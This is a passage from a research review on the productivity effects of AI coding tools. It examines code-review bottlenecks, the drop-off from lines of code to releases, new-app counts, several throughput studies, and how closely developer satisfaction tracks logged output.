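Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, revision requests per pull request nearly doubled, while pull requests stayed about the same size. The article also describes an interview from the paper about a junior engineer who could produce commits quickly but had to wait for the one senior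 engineer allowed to approve them, who looked at the work about once a week.

In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI affects both how much code developers submit and how good it is, and either can create a bottleneck in review. In an invented example that shows why quality matters so much, a team's reviewers have 100 hours a month and already use them all.

| | Changes submitted | Review hours per change | Changes approved |
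|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| With agents, same quality | 123 | 1.0 | 100 |
| With agents, lower quality | 123 | 1.2 | 83 |
| With agents, higher quality | 123 | 0.8 | 123 |

If quality stays the same, the 23 extra changes wait in the review queue and the team finishes no more than before. If each change needs 20% more reviewing, the team finishes fewer changes than it did without agents. But if the agent's code is easier to review, the team can finish all the extra changes without adding reviewers.

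The evidence on review fits the third row better than the second. A longer queue would explain longer waits, but not why reviewers ask for more revisions. There are other possible explanations for the evidence, though. Pipeline Mag notes that some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would lengthen reviews regardless of who wrote the code. Firms that adopt coding agents may also adopt AI reviewers. If the data include the AI reviewers' comments, the number of comments per review could rise without human reviewers finding more faults.

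Review also seems to have slowed at the company that tried to double its output, where AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer to get through review.

### From lines of code to releases

In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from May 2026, Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among individual developers. They tracked the effect of AI tools through six stages, from lines of code to releases, which are numbered versions of the software that people can install. The combined tools multiplied pull requests by 2.5 but releases by only 1.3.

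The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of each developer's earlier output.

| Stage | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
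| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

For people who used both kinds of agent, the researchers counted commits in pull requests that an agent opened towards agents working alone, and all other commits towards agents working alongside the developer. Agents working alone increase the number of pull requests by more than the number of commits, probably because opening pull requests is part of what they do.

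To reduce bias from busy periods, the researchers chose comparison developers who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because someone who appears not to use AI today may be using it privately.

Demirer and colleagues also applied the method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software so that it runs the same way on different computers, was associated with a lasting 23% rise in commits. Docker may help developers a little, so they treat 23% as an upper limit on the error from busy periods. That is far below the 109% rise for agents working alongside developers.

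The estimates for releases are less reliable than the others because they leave out most developers, who had made no releases in the weeks before adoption and so had no baseline. The 20% gain also varied widely by tool, from 29% for people who adopted Claude Code to about 1% for GitHub Copilot's agent and close to zero for OpenAI's Codex. Different kinds of developer adopt each tool, so these differences don't show which tool works best, but 20% is still a poor prediction for any one of them.

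The number of releases can also understate how much software reaches users. Suppose a project publishes a new version on the first of every month. If its developers go from finishing 20 changes a month to 40, the project still makes one release a month, but each contains twice as many changes. Some of the drop between pull requests and releases may therefore come from fixed release schedules.

### A model of the lost gains

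Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as checking code or deciding what to release. They fitted the model to the results for code completion, because that tool helps only with writing code. With their estimates filled in, the formula is approximately:

**multiple at the next stage = (0.75 ÷ A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)**

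A is the multiple at the previous stage, 0.75 is the weight on that stage's output, and 0.25 is the weight on human effort. The powers of three come from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means more code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage.

Code completion raised lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28 and the formula gives 1.54, a 54% rise in files changed. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives the rise in commits, and repeating this step gives the rise in each later measure.

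| Stage | Rise in the model | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

Producing even more code barely increases releases in this model. If A were infinite, files changed would rise by 59%, but releases would rise by only 9%.

The close fit isn't strong evidence for the model, because the researchers chose its two main values to match these same results. The model also assumes that people put no more effort into the later stages than before, but developers who spend less time writing code could spend more time reviewing and releasing it. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes this simplification and is highly stylised.

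The formula predicts that a 741% rise in lines of code would raise releases by about 9%, but the estimated rise for agents working alongside developers was 20%. The researchers take this as a sign that agents also help directly with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. If agents get better at those stages, the gap between growth in code and growth in releases should narrow.

### More apps, but no more use

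A release can also fail to attract users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores. On Apple's App Store, the number rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. Google's Play Store had been shrinking for years but began to recover modestly. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

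The researchers then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. They had these figures for the first three stores, and the totals were flat or falling in all three. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

One explanation is that many of the extra apps aren't very good. Another is that people have limited time for apps and trouble finding new ones, which would keep total use flat even if the apps were excellent. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. They also exclude software that companies write for their own staff or sell to other businesses, where a finished feature usually has users waiting for it.

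### Cursor in open-source projects

Extra code can also make later work harder. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He and colleagues compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. They dated adoption by when a Cursor settings file first appeared, which was mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, but the gains had gone by the third.

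The quality measures got worse and stayed worse. Over the whole period after adoption, warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to understand, rose by 42%.

Warnings and complexity are both totals for the whole project, so they go up when a project has more code. After accounting for codebase size and other changes over time, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher, meaning the code was somewhat harder to follow.

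He et al. also estimate that when a project's complexity doubles, developers add 64.5% fewer lines the following month. This could eventually slow a project considerably, but it doesn't explain why the gains disappeared so soon. By their calculation, complexity would have to triple or warnings rise fivefold to cancel out Cursor's benefit.

They think it more likely that many developers got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Gains continued in the months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. That fits the explanation, but developers are also more likely to adjust their settings in months when they are busy with the project.

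These results may not apply to companies. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, volunteers can stop using a tool whenever they like, and the study covers Cursor as it was in 2024 and 2025. At Microsoft, the gain from command-line agents was still about 20% in the third and fourth months.

### A small rise across 400 companies

DX's *AI productivity gains* reports a much smaller rise in throughput than most of the studies of individual developers. DX, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity, followed more than 400 customers for 16 months. AI use rose by an average of 65%, while pull request throughput at the median organisation rose by just under 8%. The mean was about 11%, because a few organisations had much larger increases.

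DX chose organisations with more than 100 engineers where over 75% of developers used AI tools each month, and excluded those that had been through events such as a merger or stock market listing. This makes the sample more stable, but the study has no comparison group, so nobody knows how throughput would have changed without AI. The true effect of the added AI use would be about 11% if throughput would otherwise have fallen by 3%, but only about 3% if it would have risen by 5%.

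Developers were already using AI when the study began, so the 8% also doesn't measure the effect of going from no AI to full use. This modest gain is in pull requests, so it might not mean more finished work. DX says it is still investigating whether the companies with the largest increases have real gains or inflated counts.

In follow-up interviews, the most common explanation for the small gains was that coding isn't the main bottleneck. DX cites Microsoft research that found developers spend only about 14% of their time coding.

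### Are issue counts any better?

The number of resolved issues, like the number of changes, depends on how a team divides its work. One team's issue might be to correct a spelling mistake and another's to add a payment page. If firms gave developers larger tasks once they had agents, the number of resolved issues could stay flat while output grew.

Chen and Stratton tested this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average prediction didn't change after firms adopted AI, which is good evidence against a large shift towards bigger tasks. But if the prediction relies on the written description of the issue, it would miss work that isn't in the description. For example, a developer might use an agent to add thorough tests to a small bug fix without changing the issue's description.

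A more serious problem is that many Jira issues have little to do with writing code. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton sorted about 17 million issues from 500 firms into types of work. Before AI, 54% of a worker's monthly tasks were coding that needs little knowledge of the company, which Chen and Stratton considered exposed to AI. The rest included administration and security work.

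Suppose agents help developers resolve 23% more exposed issues, matching the rise in pull requests, and have no effect on other issues. The total would then rise by about 12% (0.54 × 23%), which is roughly the largest rise consistent with the 718-firm study's results. If that study counts every kind of issue, coding tasks could have risen fairly sharply even if the total rose only a little. Counting epics avoids part of this problem because an epic is a whole feature or project, but epics also include plenty of work that isn't coding.

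Agents may also let developers do useful work that never becomes an issue, so a count of resolved issues would miss it. Someone who notices a confusing error message can ask an agent to fix it in less time than it takes to fill in a Jira form. The count can also overstate useful work, because faulty AI code leads to bug reports, and each one that a developer fixes adds a resolved issue.

Issue counts are still a better guide than pull request counts to whether a firm is getting more done, because an issue usually starts with something somebody wanted, while an agent can open many pull requests nobody asked for. If a firm's pull requests rise by 23% while its issue and epic counts barely change, it has good reason to ask what the extra changes are for.

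### Have firms had time to adapt?

Jellyfish suggests that it may be too soon to see an effect on finished work. Coding agents are very recent, and new tools often help only after companies reorganise around them. Jellyfish adds that many firms have used AI for low-risk jobs, such as fixing old bugs, instead of the features customers are waiting for. A large project can take many months, so a firm that adopted agents in late 2025 may have completed few new projects by March 2026, when the August paper's data ends.

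Some firms are already using AI to review code. *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub as saying that more than one in five code reviews on its platform now involve an agent. Atlassian, which makes Jira, says its AI reviewer cut the time pull requests take from start to finish by 30.8%. Atlassian sells the reviewer, and faster reviews help only if they still catch the faults that matter.

Faster review can also raise throughput without producing more software. After Jellyfish turned on an AI reviewer for its own developers, the number of pull requests doubled, but their average size fell from 1,481 lines to 268, which implies about 64% less code in total. Jellyfish concludes that its developers were dividing their work into smaller pieces rather than doing more of it. The smaller pull requests may well have been easier to review.

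Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer recommends companies use smaller teams and move people to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Whether that works depends on why review is slow. If there are just more changes, extra reviewers will clear the queue. If agents' code needs more correction, a firm may gain more by making developers test and tidy it before review.

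## Do the measures agree with how satisfied developers are?

The measures seem to agree only loosely with how satisfied developers are. Most developers like their AI coding tools and believe the tools make them more productive, even in some studies where the logs show no clear change. But the studies that compare attitudes with logs are small, measure use of the tool instead of output, or take the attitudes from one group and the logs from another.

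The question matters because researchers often use developer satisfaction as a stand-in for productivity. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a systematic review in which satisfaction surveys were the most common way to measure productivity.

### Three different questions

Surveys ask about three things that are easy to confuse:

- Satisfaction with the tool is how much developers like using it.
- Job satisfaction is how they feel about their work as a whole.
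- Perceived productivity is how productive they think they are, or how much more productive they think the tool has made them.

A developer who likes an AI assistant may still be unhappy at work, for example if the team expects layoffs. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), only 22% of the 18,876 people who answered said they were happy at work, while 33% were not happy and 45% chose "complacent". Fewer were happy than the year before. Job satisfaction can therefore fall while AI tools spread, though these figures don't show that AI made anyone unhappy.

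Job satisfaction and perceived productivity seem to affect each other. *Towards a theory of software developer job satisfaction and perceived productivity* (Storey, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) develops this theory from earlier research and surveys at a large software company. It defines job satisfaction as an internal state in which people judge their experience of the job favourably or unfavourably. For example, a developer who gets a faster build system may feel more productive and therefore enjoy the job more, which may in turn make them feel more productive.

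DX's *The Bi-Directional Relationship Between Developer Satisfaction and Productivity*, a summary of the paper, lists what else predicted job satisfaction and perceived productivity. The main factors for job satisfaction were doing work that has an impact, feeling important and having a good work culture. For perceived productivity, they were autonomy, good engineering systems and work that has an impact. Murphy-Hill, Sadowski and colleagues (2019) surveyed 622 developers at three companies for *What Predicts Software Developers' Productivity?* and similarly found that enthusiasm for the job was among the strongest correlates of self-rated productivity.

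There is limited evidence that satisfaction and perceived productivity influence each other. Storey and colleagues found that each helped predict the other in regressions, but a regression on answers from a single survey can't establish which came first. Their theory is also about how productive people feel. They chose not to use logs, which can miss valuable work such as helping a new colleague. So the theory gives no reason to expect that a developer who becomes happier will complete more changes.

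### Matching answers to the same person's logs

Studies that match each developer's survey answers to their own logs provide the best evidence, because company averages can hide the connection between satisfaction and throughput. Suppose two companies each give an AI tool to four developers, two of whom like it. At one company, the two who like the tool each complete four more changes a month, and the other two complete no more than before. At the other company, the two who dislike it each complete four more, and the two who like it complete no more than before. Both companies would report that half their developers were satisfied and that throughput rose by an average of two changes a month per developer.

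Perceived productivity was weakly correlated with coding time even before AI tools. Beller, Orgovan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 81 developers who worked on Microsoft Windows to rate their productivity each day from one to five stars. They collected 1,479 ratings over five weeks and compared them with logs of the developers' computer activity. Coding time explained 7% of the variation in the ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.26. Time in other applications explained another two percentage points.

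Personal rating habits mattered far more. Once the model allowed for some people giving more stars than others, it explained 34% of the variation. Adding what developers reported about their day raised this to 47%. Developers rated days with more interruptions than usual about half a star lower, and travel days nearly a whole star lower. A company that compares different developers' satisfaction scores is therefore partly comparing how generously they use the scale, and would learn more from changes in each person's score.

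### Acceptance rate and feeling productive

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study to match survey answers with usage logs for an AI coding tool. In early 2022, when GitHub Copilot was a code-completion tool in a free technical preview, the researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage records. Respondents rated their agreement with "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot" and 11 related statements, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

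Acceptance rate predicted this score better than any other measure of use, including the amount of code accepted per hour and the share of accepted suggestions that survived unchanged for up to ten minutes. GitHub's *Research* (2022) suggests this is because developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a good starting point.

But even acceptance rate, the best predictor, had a correlation of only 0.24 with the score, so it explained about 6% of the variation in people's scores. The study also can't show whether developers who felt more productive completed more changes, because the records covered what happened to Copilot's suggestions and not what the developers shipped. All the researchers worked at GitHub, which had an interest in finding a simple measure of Copilot's value.

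Answers to the statements were also highly correlated with each other. One likely explanation is that people answered every question based on their general impression of Copilot, including those about frustration, speed and enjoyment. If so, adding more such questions to a survey provides less new information than it appears to.

### Microsoft's diary trial

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that measured both attitudes and output. The researchers invited engineers from a random list of 10,000 at Microsoft in the summer of 2023, when many had not yet tried Copilot. They randomly assigned those new to the tool to start using it for three weeks or to keep working without it. A third group already used Copilot and continued to do so. Everyone answered a survey before and after the trial and received a short diary form each day. The researchers also had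 logs from the three weeks of the trial and the six weeks before it.

Of the 106 engineers in the final sample, 35 started using Copilot, 29 went without it and 42 continued using it. The new users' attitudes changed quickly, but the logs showed no significant effect.

| Measure | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "I like using AI coding tools" (five-point scale) | 2.72 to 3.61 | below 0.0001 |
| "AI coding tools are useful" (five-point scale) | 2.93 to 3.51 | 0.001 |
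| Pull requests | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| Code changed | −89.9 | 0.5 |
| Development time, in minutes | −21.1 | 0.6 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. The survey rows compare new users with their own earlier answers, while the log rows use difference-in-differences to compare new users with the control group.

The comparison with a control group matters for attitudes too. New Copilot users became more likely to agree that they had a unique set of technical skills, but agreement rose by almost exactly as much among engineers without Copilot. Without that comparison, a researcher might easily have credited Copilot with boosting the new users' confidence.

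Butler and colleagues asked engineers how AI tools had affected their feelings about work, and 38% of the 88 written answers described no change. Among the rest, the most common answer was that work had become more satisfying or felt good, followed by work being less boring. A few people worried about being replaced. However, engineers' ratings of how they felt at work, on a five-point scale, didn't change significantly. Their trust in AI tools didn't change significantly either, although they came to like Copilot.

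The paper's abstract also says that 84% of participants reported positive changes in how they worked. But in the results section, 84% is the share of coded comments that were positive, and one person could contribute several comments.

### Could the trial have detected a modest gain?

The three-week trial was almost certainly too small to reliably detect a 20% gain in pull requests. In the larger Copilot trial at Microsoft, developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial began. At that rate, the 35 new users in the three-week trial would complete about 90 pull requests and the control group about 75. A 20% gain would add only 18 to the new users' total. Even if the counts varied no more than random events do, a trial of this size would detect a true 20% gain only about one time in five. Real counts vary more, because some developers are on call, on holiday or busy planning.

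The result for development time is just as imprecise. Working back from the p-value gives a plausible range from a fall of about 100 minutes to a rise of about 60. The paper doesn't say whether these are minutes per day or per week.

Butler and colleagues also report the statistical power of each test, the chance that it detects a real effect. They give 0.06 for code changed, which is close to no chance, and 1.0 for pull requests and development time, which would mean certain detection. They don't say how large an effect these figures assume. A power of 1.0 would be reassuring for a 10% gain, but not for a gain of several hundred per cent.

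Other problems would have made a gain harder to see. About a quarter of the control group tried AI tools anyway, and about a quarter of the treatment group never used them. Removing people who broke the rules shrank the sample and partly upset the balance from random assignment. People with access to AI mentioned using it in only 56% of their diary entries. When they didn't use it, they had often spent the day in meetings or designing something.

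The trial is good evidence that developers can come to like a tool within three weeks, but only weak evidence that Copilot had no effect on output. The combined result from three larger trials was a gain of about 26%. Butler and colleagues don't report whether the engineers whose opinion of AI improved most also increased their output most, though they could have tested this with the same data.

### Surveys and logs from different people

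*Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports a satisfaction score of 72% from a deployment to more than 400 developers, who accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions and 20% of its suggested lines. The gap between satisfaction and acceptance means little, because developers can reject two suggestions in a moment and still find the tool worthwhile if the third is useful.

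JetBrains, which makes code editors, has the longest set of logs. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 400 users of its AI Assistant with 400 non-users between October 2022 and October 2024. The researchers also surveyed 62 professional developers who used AI tools. These developers came from a separate research panel, so the researchers couldn't compare anyone's answers with that person's logs.

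| Topic | Survey of 62 AI users | Monthly trend in logs, AI users | Monthly trend in logs, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity (typed characters) | 82.3% said it rose | +587 | +75 |
| Editing (deletions) | 43.5% said it rose, 50% saw no change | +102 | +7.6 |
| Switching context (returns to the editor) | 25.8% said it rose, 53.2% saw no change | +6.4 | −7.6 |

The average AI user's monthly typing rose by 587 characters every month, so by the end of two years they were typing about 13,500 more characters a month than at the start, compared with about 1,700 more for non-users. In the survey, 71% of respondents were satisfied with AI tools and 56.5% said they spent less time coding.

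Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that AI has changed how developers work in ways they don't always notice. That is plausible for switching between windows, which people do without thinking. But the two groups might also have given different answers or produced different logs. More typing is also compatible with less coding time, because a developer can type more characters in fewer hours.

The way the researchers chose the groups probably exaggerates the difference in typing. AI users had to use the assistant at least once every month from April to October 2024, so they were active in the editor in each of those months. Non-users only needed some activity in October 2022 and October 2024, and months without any counted as zero. Someone who moved into management in 2023 and barely opened the editor again could be a non-user but not an AI user. But non-users could have used ChatGPT or Copilot,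 which would make the groups look more alike. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the difference.

### High satisfaction with little time saved

Even without logs, a survey can show whether developers' satisfaction matches the time they say they save. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers about GitHub Copilot from 2,989 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon. Although 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, which is under 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

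Among the 2,754 people who answered both questions, the correlation between satisfaction and estimated time saved was 0.34, so the estimates explained about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied but estimated they saved no more than half an hour a week, while more than 100 were neutral or dissatisfied but estimated they saved over two hours.

The true connection may be somewhat stronger, because the top answer, "2+ hours", grouped someone who saved two hours with someone who saved ten. But both answers are opinions. Chen and colleagues considered adding usage data, such as acceptance rates, but couldn't get it reliably for every engineer, and the survey was anonymous.

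They then interviewed 11 developers and managers about what productivity with AI meant to them. Besides how many tasks they finished, the interviewees mentioned things that a count of changes captures very little of: being able to solve problems without asking a colleague, how frustrating or tiring the work was, how easy their code was to review, whether they were still building expertise, and whether the work felt like their own.

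### Feeling productive while the work gets worse

Developers can also continue to feel highly productive while other parts of their experience get worse. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers from 28 countries in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Ninety-five users of AI assistants completed both surveys.

In each survey, 84% of respondents said AI had improved their productivity. But among those who answered twice, the share who said AI had worsened at least one of mental effort, speed of feedback and flow rose from 14% to 27%. Flow was the most common complaint. One participant wrote that using AI "does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process".

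Vella and Blincoe call this a paradox, though looking only at the 27% makes the deterioration seem more general than it was. Average ratings for feedback, flow and mental effort all stayed better than neutral. The improvement in feedback was statistically significant, while the other two ratings fell by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

They also found that changes in experience didn't predict changes in perceived productivity. But a sample of this size could easily miss a connection, because 77% of people gave exactly the same productivity rating both times. The study also covered only people who were still using AI at the second survey, so it left out anyone who had given up in frustration.

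### Job satisfaction and valuable work

DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on software delivery, has asked developers about their jobs as well as their AI tools. Its *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) uses DORA's 2024 survey to estimate the outcomes associated with a 25% increase in a person's AI adoption.

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Flow | +2.6% |
| Job satisfaction | +2.2% |
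| Perceived productivity | +2.1% |
| Burnout | −0.6% |
| Time on valuable work | −2.6% |
| Speed of software delivery | −1.5% |
| Stability of software delivery | −7.2% |

People who used AI more were happier and felt more productive, but they also reported spending less time on work they considered valuable and slightly slower delivery. To explain the drop in time spent on valuable work, DORA proposes a "vacuum hypothesis": AI helps people finish this work sooner, and the freed time fills with meetings and other chores that AI does little to reduce. For example, if AI cuts a developer's valuable work from 20 hours a week to 18 for the same result, the share of the week spent on that work falls, but the developer has lost nothing and may be pleased.

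The hypothesis fits the numbers, but DORA proposed it after seeing them. The estimates also come from a survey, so they could reflect enthusiastic people both using AI more and rating their jobs more highly. The delivery figures come from respondents' reports about their team's software, and they measure how fast changes reach users, not how many changes each developer completes.

Some of the pattern had reversed a year later. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025, links AI use to faster delivery, though delivery was still less stable. More than 80% of respondents believed AI had made them more productive. The Agile Admin, a practitioners' blog, notes that AI use was now associated with more valuable work but not with less friction or burnout. It also raises the possibility of a placebo effect, in which believing that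 a tool helps makes people work better. The 2025 estimates don't cover job satisfaction, so they can't show whether its link to AI use lasted.

Perceived time savings have since fallen. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes an Atlassian survey in which the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed clearly less friction than before AI. Over the same year, the tools improved and the number of changes rose at companies such as Meta. Developers may now be comparing their work with last year, when they already had AI, instead of with the time before they had it. Different people may also have answered the two surveys, or excitement may have inflated the earlier figure.

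### The study nobody seems to have published

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no large published study that links individual developers' satisfaction scores to their change throughput or active coding time when they use AI tools. Vella and Blincoe note in their review of earlier research that analyses of repository activity don't collect responses from the developers. Some researchers have combined long-term activity data with a survey, but they ran the survey only once, so they couldn't tell whether developers became more satisfied as their output rose.

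Large companies already hold much of the necessary data. Google, for example, has matched quarterly survey answers to its logs to check its measure of focused work. A similar study could ask the same developers every quarter about the AI tool, their job and their productivity, then compare changes in each person's answers with changes in their throughput and coding hours. This would remove the effect of the differences in rating habits that Beller, Orgovan and colleagues found. Busy periods could still distort the result, since a deadline can raise output and lower satisfaction regardless of the AI tool.

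Privacy is a serious obstacle to comparing the measures with developers' survey answers. Developers may be less honest about their job if their employer can connect the answers to their names, and an anonymous survey like BNY Mellon's rules out the comparison. Some developers also decline when asked for permission. In the diary trial, 337 engineers completed the first survey, but only 269 agreed to join the study, which required access to their logs.

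### Why satisfaction and output can diverge

AI tools can remove tedious work without saving much time. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises a survey of 481 programmers who were keen to hand over tasks such as writing tests and documentation. An engineer in the diary trial, impressed by the documentation Copilot produced, wrote, "I'll happily write docs like this forever." If developers then write documentation and tests they would once have skipped, they may be happier and the code may be better, but throughput and coding time will show no gain.

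Work can also feel easier without being faster, as seems to have happened for some developers in METR's 2025 trial. When AI does save time, developers may not use that time to make more changes, so the saving can make them more satisfied without increasing throughput.

Novelty probably explains some of the enthusiasm in short studies. In 2023, Copilot was new and constantly in the news, and three weeks isn't long enough for the excitement to wear off. Novelty can't easily explain why perceived productivity held steady for six months among the engineers in Vella and Blincoe's study. But by the second survey, 82% were using a different combination of AI tools, so they often had something new to try.

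Output can also rise while satisfaction falls if developers spend more time reviewing code. In Vella and Blincoe's second survey, 82% of engineers said they spent less time writing code, and their work had shifted towards checking it. Developers who became programmers because they enjoy writing code may dislike this shift even if they finish more changes.

The gain and the extra work may also go to different people. A developer who uses an agent to complete three more changes gets the higher count and perhaps the satisfaction, while a colleague has three more changes to review. At the company that set out to double its output, each reviewer ended up reviewing about twice as many changes. A survey limited to whether people like their own coding tool would not measure how those reviewers feel about their colleagues' tools.
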